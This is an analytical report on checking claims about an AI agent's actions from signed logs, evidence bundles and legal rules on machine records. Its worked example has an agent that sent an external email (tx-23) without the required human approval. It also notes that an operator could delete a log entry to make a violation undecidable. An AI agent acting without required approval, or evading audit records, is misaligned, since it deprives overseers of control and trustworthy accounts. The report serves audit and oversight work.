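Tests on synthetic cases omit much of what a real dispute involves. The researchers generated the bundles with their own software and ran the log and the witness under one administration. No organisations disagreed about which policy applied, and no human reviewer had to interpret a result. Many tests reused the same few cases, so the totals can't be used to estimate how often false evidence would be accepted in practice.

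The paper's guarantees also don't cover stolen keys, collusion among the parties that produce the evidence, compromised systems or bad decisions by the agents. Its timings come from a local prototype and don't include network delays or the work of managing keys across organisations. If nobody preserved a bundle, the software can't support any finding about the event, and the researchers don't treat a missing bundle as proof that the event never happened.

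The software checks each event separately, so accepting 1,200 bundles doesn't rule out a 1,201st event. The March claim is about every email, so verifying it requires another step.

### The email case in five states

Zhao and colleagues do this by following the March claim through five states of evidence. The last column of the table gives the verdict the verifier would reach from each state alone.

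| State | Evidence | Finding for the email | March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Configuration only | The agent may email any domain, and its settings include an approval step | None, because the file records no emails | Undecidable |
| B. Three agreeing records (tx-19) | The agent, the authorization server and the gateway recorded the same recipient and attachment hash, and the server recorded a prior approval | Met P-7 | Undecidable until the verifier has matched every other delivery |
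| C. Confirmation without a grant (tx-23) | The agent logged a chat confirmation, the gateway logged the delivery, and the complete grant log contains no matching grant | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
| D. Lost server log (tx-31) | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is gone | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E. Signed log with one email too few | The agent's log passes every check and contains three emails, but the gateway recorded four | Undecidable for the fourth email | Undecidable |

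The configuration in state A helps answer a different question, whether the agent's permissions were broader than its task required. The agent could email anyone, although its task involved one outside lawyer, and a buyer might reasonably object to that.

In state C, the gateway's record shows that tx-23 left from the agent's account, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. Without that entry, the evidence would not rule out that a person with access to the account sent tx-23, as with the fourth email in state E. An operator could therefore make a contradicted claim undecidable by deleting the entry, unless the gateway had also recorded which program sent the email.

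Examining the email more closely can't make up for the loss of the server's log in state D. Nian and colleagues describe a method that recovers some facts after logs disappear by using statistical marks hidden in the text that agents generate. In tests, an auditor could use these marks to attribute 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Such marks might identify which agent wrote tx-31, but they can't show whether a person approved it.

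Together, the five states contradict the March claim because of tx-23, despite the uncertainty about the other two emails. If tx-23 did not exist, the claim would be undecidable, and the verifier would name the records that could settle it: the server's log for the lost hour and a record of which program sent the fourth email.

Those records may turn up later. Garg and colleagues' algorithm returns the undecided part of a policy, and they prove that a fuller log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies this remainder. The verifier can therefore continue without starting again. If someone recovered the lost hour from a backup, the verifier could go straight to the grant for tx-31.

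Garg and colleagues also estimate that software could decide every condition in 17 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule's 84 clauses on transmitting information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

### Why one exception is enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that state C contradicts the claim in every possible history of March that fits the records. Their proof uses the same assumptions as the lemma on identical records, including that the gateway records deliveries accurately and that the agent's team never invents an action.

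In every history that could have left these records, the agent sent tx-23, because the gateway recorded the delivery and the agent recorded sending it. A complete grant log would contain any grant that covered the email, and the agent's team can't alter that log. It contains no such grant, so none existed in any of these histories. P-7 requires such a grant, so the claim that every email met P-7 is false in all of them.

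Supporting a claim takes much more evidence than contradicting it. Suppose the claim is that every email an agent sent in a month was authorized, and the records show 400 emails. One email with no valid grant in a complete grant log can contradict the claim. To support it, the verifier must match all 400 emails to valid grants and also have evidence that the agent had no other way to send email. An operator may therefore receive a verdict of "undecidable" only because it kept too few records.

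The proof requires a grant log that is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant, up to the moment the agent sent the email. P-7 lets a person approve a batch in advance, so a grant for an email on 6 March could date from February.

If the hour lost in state D came after tx-23, it has no effect on the finding, because P-7 requires approval beforehand. If it came before tx-23 and someone could have issued a grant for the email in that hour, the verifier could not rule one out, and the finding for tx-23 would be undecidable. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that the log is complete for the relevant period, but a verifier in a real case would have to check the dates.

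### Common errors and how they show in a report

Each error in the table shows in the wording of a report, so a careful reader can often find it without seeing the records.

| Error | Wording that reveals it | Wording that the records justify |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a valid signature as truth | "The signed log confirms that Alvarez approved tx-23." | "The agent's log contains a chat confirmation under Alvarez's account. Its signature is valid." |
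| Reading silence as compliance | "The log shows no unauthorized emails." | "The agent's log contains three emails. The gateway recorded four." |
| Reading a lost log as a violation | "The agent sent tx-31 without authorization." | "No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31. The server's log for that hour is lost." |
| Applying today's policy | "The emails complied with P-7." | "We applied P-7, version 3, which was in force throughout March." |

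A report that relies on a signature should also name the record's writer. The software that accepted the wrong MRI result made a related mistake by relying on signatures that were all valid but together didn't establish the fact in dispute.

A report should give separate numbers for compliant, violating and undecidable emails. Suppose 340 of 400 emails complied and the other 60 are undecidable. "No violations found in 400 emails" would be accurate, but most readers would think that all 400 complied. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes an audit with the results pass, fail and indeterminate, warns against grouping indeterminate results with passes, because a system that nobody could examine would then appear to conform. It adds that privacy, security and trade secrets frequently cause indeterminate results.

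Treating missing evidence as failure can be a reasonable precaution when screening an agent's work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) marks a requirement as "unmet" when its software runs out of time to determine whether it was met, and adds a marker showing that evidence is missing. In a dispute, however, somebody may copy "unmet" into a summary without the marker, and the operator would then face an accusation that the records don't support.

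In *PeerReview* (2007), a system for detecting faulty machines on a network, a machine that doesn't answer a message is suspected of being faulty until it answers. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* also treats "suspected" and "exposed" as separate results. Similarly, a verifier could give the operator a deadline to produce the server's log and, if the deadline passes without it, report that the request is still outstanding. This would put some pressure on the operator without asserting that the agent broke a rule.

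Applying the wrong version of a policy can make a verifier miss a violation or report one that didn't happen. Suppose the firm issues version 4 of P-7 in May and accepts chat confirmations from then on. A verifier who in October applies version 4 to earlier actions would wrongly clear tx-23. If version 4 instead banned batch approvals, the verifier would wrongly flag compliant March emails as violations. A policy named without its version and dates is a warning sign. A policy profile needs the same details, because readers can't tell much from "the bundle passed" without knowing which checks were on.

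A language model that drafts the verdict may introduce errors. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models acting as judges choose answers such as "not enough information" too rarely, even when their instructions allow them. The verifier can reduce this risk by having the model assess each part of the claim separately and using an ordinary program to combine the results under the fixed decision rule. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* divides the work this way, but acknowledges that the verdict can still be wrong if the model misses a requirement or misreads the evidence.

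### What a report should state

Much of a report's content can be prepared before any dispute. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, on which the developer of an agent system answers one question on each of the five dimensions of auditability and a sixth on what happens if logs are missing. On the sample card for Aegis, their own firewall, their answer to the sixth question is that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence. Zhao and colleagues use the answers to fill in the worksheet for a particular claim.

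For the March claim, the verifier's report could contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The firm's public statement, "a person approves every external email", beside the version checked: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway. The firm supplied all three |
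| Keys relied on | The key for each signed record, its owner and dates, where the verifier obtained its fingerprint, and how many separate administrations control the keys |
| Verdict | Contradicted by tx-23, provided that the grant log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant |
| Missing records | The server's log for the hour of tx-31, the identity of the program that sent the fourth email, and an outside checkpoint for the agent's log |
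| Out of reach | What Alvarez understood or intended, and who is legally responsible |

The report should also include the decision rule and the date the operator agreed to it. The server's lost log needs its own entry under record-keeping. That entry would be about the storage migration and would not count tx-31 as a violation.

The verifier should state the verdict and its condition in the same sentence, because a reader may see only a summary. The verifier should also attach the evidence bundle, the policy text and the exact version of the checking software. If the firm disputes the finding on tx-23, another verifier can then repeat the check and look for a grant the first one missed.

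## Put the verdict before a regulator or a court

A verifier can only ask the firm for the authorization server's log, while a regulator or a court can often compel the firm to hand it over. Regulators and courts work under their own rules about which records must exist, who may see them and what they prove.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it.

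| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |
| 21 | Provider | On a reasoned request, give a competent authority the documents that demonstrate conformity and access to the logs under the provider's control |
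| 74 | Provider | Give market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient |

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The legislators could therefore have specified fields for other systems, including one for a human approver, but chose not to.

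As Zhao and colleagues note, the article leaves open which records settle a claim. It also doesn't specify who must write the log, and it requires neither a signature nor a second record from another party. A provider could comply with a log that its own harness writes and its staff can edit.

The six-month minimum is short for a dispute. Transaction tx-23 was sent on 6 March, so if the firm's agent were a high-risk system, the firm might lawfully delete the log entry in early September, before a verifier who started work in October could see it. Other laws may require longer storage, but a client who expects a dispute should ask the firm in writing to preserve the logs well before the six months end.

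Articles 21 and 74 give a right of access only to public authorities, not to the client. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand that the deployer explain the system's role. That explanation is the deployer's own account, and the person can't use it to check the underlying records.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. The new dates apply to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26.

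| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply | Only after a significant change in design |

The amendment takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including the duty to keep logs, into the machinery rules. A commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives 2 August 2028 as the target date for these requirements too.

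Article 74 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone in the same way. But until December 2027, an authority using its Article 74 powers can't fault a provider for lacking logs that Article 12 doesn't yet require.

### Two standards for logging

Standards bodies are working on the details that the Act omits. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging. Its published summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. The standard entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. At that stage, national members vote on whether to approve the text and can no longer change its substance.

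The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A European standard can have a legal effect that an international one lacks. If the Commission cites the European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers.

That presumption would concern the system's design. An authority could presume that the firm's agent was able to log its emails properly and still have no reason to believe the entry for tx-23. It would need the checks on alteration, completeness and authority to believe that entry.

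### How a US court authenticates a machine record

In a US federal court, a party that offers a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. The threshold is low, and meeting it doesn't prove that the record is true. For electronic records, a party can often use a written certificate instead of calling a witness.

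| Federal Rule of Evidence | What the party shows | What the other side can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | A process or system produces an accurate result | Whether it did so on this occasion |
| 902(13) | A qualified person certifies that such a system generated the record | Whether the information in the record is reliable |
| 902(14) | A qualified person certifies that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes | Whether someone changed the original before the copy |
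| 803(6) | The business made the record at the time as part of its regular activity | Whether the source or the method of preparation is untrustworthy |

If the client sues and wants to use the mail gateway's log, an engineer who knows the gateway can certify under Rule 902(13) how it records deliveries. A technician can hash both the log on the server and the copy, then certify under Rule 902(14) that the hashes match. The client has to notify the firm and give it a fair chance to challenge the certificates.

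According to the official committee note on Rule 902(13), certifying a spreadsheet establishes only that it came from the computer, so the opponent can still argue that its contents are unreliable. The client would need an outside checkpoint to show that nobody had rewritten the log before the technician copied it.

The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It restricts the use of statements that people make outside court, but US courts generally hold that it doesn't cover output a machine produces by itself. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map pin that Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates. However, one entry in an agent's log may combine a time from the system clock, a sentence typed by a user and a summary written by a language model. A court may have to treat these parts differently, so the evidence bundle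 should identify who or what wrote each log and each field in it.

If a log is missing, a court can impose consequences that a verifier can't. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can order remedies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit but lost it for good because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. But the court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. Losing the server's log for tx-31 in a storage migration would probably not meet that test without evidence of intent, which is consistent with a verdict of "undecidable". It also means that careless record-keeping may have few consequences for the firm.

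### No ruling yet on an agent's log

As of the end of August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, no US order had directly tested the authentication of an agent's log. The nearest decisions concern related questions. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, a June 2026 order on using generative AI to select documents for disclosure, the court refused to require further validation because nobody had identified a specific deficiency in what the company had produced.

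In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal declined to treat the airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline. The customer's screenshot of the chatbot's misleading reply about fares served as a second record, so the tribunal didn't have to rely on the airline's logs.

### Proposed Rule 707

The US judiciary has considered a stricter test for some machine output. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output helps the court, is based on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods properly applied. Output from simple instruments such as thermometers would be exempt.

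The rule probably wouldn't cover a gateway's record that an email left at 3:40 p.m., because a witness wouldn't need expertise to report that time. It would probably cover a language model's conclusion that every March email complied with P-7, so the rule would matter more to someone presenting an automated verdict than to someone presenting the underlying logs.

Law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing US evidence rules mostly suffice (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). They already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. But he finds a gap when ordinary witnesses testify about AI output. No rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

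Rule 707 would have narrowed that gap, but it has stalled. The committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, and in May 2026 the committee did not advance it. In June the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for revision and further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at a meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

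The American Association for Justice had objected that the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics warned that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts it would require. The US Department of Justice, which cast the dissenting vote in 2025, considered the existing rule on experts adequate.

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed requiring parties who rely on AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In November the proposal was awaiting approval by the province's attorney general. Disclosing an agent's prompts would help show what the operator had asked for, but the court would still need another source to confirm that none had been left out.

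### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British courts trusted an operator's records too readily in the Post Office cases. The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

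Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, because it had become burdensome and seemed to serve little purpose. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

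A subpostmaster accused of theft therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the error records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon. A court still convicted her in 2010 and sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

The facts came out in a civil case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A prosecutor who presented a Horizon record as the subpostmaster's own account was therefore wrong about who could write it.

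The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

The presumption outlasted those convictions. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence generated by software. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, and several colleagues had already proposed a practical alternative in which a party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known bugs, error logs, changes and security audits, and would have to prove reliability if these raised doubts.

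That proposal would suit agents' logs. The client would receive the records needed to raise a specific doubt, and the firm wouldn't have to prove that its software was perfect. Even a complete list of known bugs would not have revealed every false shortfall, so a court should also ask for a second record, such as a bank's record of the same payments.

### The privatization of proof

The subpostmasters' difficulty recurs in disputes about algorithms. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which a claimant needs evidence to justify access to a system, and needs access to get the evidence. The paper calls this the privatization of proof when a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

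The researchers assembled cases from their own knowledge, a legal casebook, news reports, citations and AI-assisted searches. These cases can show which arguments companies use, but not how common each one is. Some companies argue that a general description of the system is enough, or that a human made the final decision. Others rely on trade secrets, privacy or cost.

The researchers did survey one group of disputes in full, those over the source code of TrueAllele, proprietary software that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where defendants sought the code. A California court refused in 2015, partly because published articles and validation studies were available. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in 2021 after noting that the software's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies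 offered in its support.

Unlike most claimants, the New Jersey defendant could point to a concrete reason why a description of the method wasn't enough. A court in an earlier case had ordered the release of the code for FST, another DNA program, and an audit found that the code discarded some data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The program's documentation hadn't revealed this.

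Access can also fail to settle a dispute. Houston teachers who challenged their performance scores got an expert access to part of the source code, but the expert still couldn't reproduce the scores. In a Canadian immigration case, officials had deleted the working spreadsheets every day, so there was nothing left to disclose.

Cen and colleagues propose that courts decide access disputes in three steps:

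1. Ask whether the claimant lacks the evidence to prove the claim but could prove it with the other side's access. If not, refuse the request.
2. Compare the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. Grant the request if benefit ÷ risk is at least as high for the requested access as for the baseline.
3. Let the company offer an alternative that serves the same purpose at no worse a ratio.

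For tx-23, the client has the email but can't show that no grant covered it. The baseline would be any grant for that recipient and file, with evidence that the grant log is complete for the relevant period. A demand for every grant the firm ever issued would probably fail the second step. At the third step, the firm could offer to let a neutral expert search the full log and check it against an outside checkpoint, without showing the client other people's records.

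The third step is the most useful, because it focuses the argument on what the claimant needs to prove. The ratio in the second step looks more exact than it is. The company knows the most about the risk of disclosure and has a reason to exaggerate it, and doubling a request's estimated risk halves its ratio. No real court has tested the proposal.

### Stewart's 168 cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, tried to measure how access to evidence relates to the outcome of disputes about algorithms. The sample contains 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, found through legal databases, enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups. The cases cover areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

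| Claimant's access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of resolved cases won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Explanations made little difference. Claimants with access won more than 90% of resolved cases whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

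The contrast in the table is large, but only 11 of the cases without access have been resolved. If claimants without access won all 17 of their open cases, their success rate would rise to 64%. If claimants with access lost all of theirs, their rate would fall to 72%. Claimants with access would still succeed more often if both happened, but most of the gap would disappear.

Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success. Lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. The coding could also class a case as having access because it was strong. In borderline cases, claimants who could make specific, testable allegations counted as having partial access, while those with general allegations counted as having none.

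One person did all the coding. When that person recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the access category matched in 47, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Another table in the paper lists 13 resolved cases without access, not 11. Some classifications are also doubtful. The paper lists *Twitter v. Taamneh* as a case with full access that failed because of online platforms' legal immunity, but the US Supreme Court decided it under an anti-terrorism law, before the claimants could obtain the company's internal records.

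Stewart proposes a right to test the system. A rejected job applicant could submit up to 50 altered versions of the application to see whether changing the graduation year, for example, changed the score. The employer would have to run them on the version of the model that made the original decision. This would suit scoring systems, whose decisions depend on inputs that a person can vary. It would help much less with tx-23, because test emails can't show whether Alvarez approved that one.

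### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audit duties, and California's AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors. The 2025 text of the California bill would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published their details and accepted reports of misconduct. Auditors would have given their audit reports to the companies they audited.

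A register helps a client identify an auditor, but it doesn't let the client repeat the audit. To make that possible, the auditor would have to preserve the evidence bundle and the means of rechecking it, and a second auditor would need a right to use them. Without that right, the client gets a more independent opinion than the firm's own but still has to take it on trust.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and security

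Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that developers of forensic AI tools are reluctant to reveal methods that took years and a great deal of money to build. A hearing on reliability might also expose their error rates and training data. Courts can issue protective orders that restrict who sees the material. Checking a claim about approvals seldom requires the model's weights or source code, so the firm could produce the relevant grants with inclusion proofs and keep its technology secret.

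Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing logs, because they contain information about people outside the dispute. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to keep output logs that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a narrower arrangement later replaced the order. In late 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A sample can show how often a model reproduces newspaper articles, but for a claim about every email, the parties could use a complete list of hashes and open only the disputed entries.

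The same case shows how control of the machines can affect the amount of work involved. OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines to search its training data on. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the work, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a long list of facts, which OpenAI said amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests. An expert who works on the other side's machines should therefore export a hash of the results at the end of each day and leave it with someone neutral.

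Security can also justify limits, because a detailed agent log may show an attacker which systems the agent can reach and which controls have stopped it. The EU AI Act allows authorities to inspect data remotely under security safeguards and binds them to confidentiality. A court can have an expert examine the log on the firm's premises and report only the fields that the claim requires. The expert would need to see the whole log to check that it was complete, so the client would have to trust the expert's finding on completeness.
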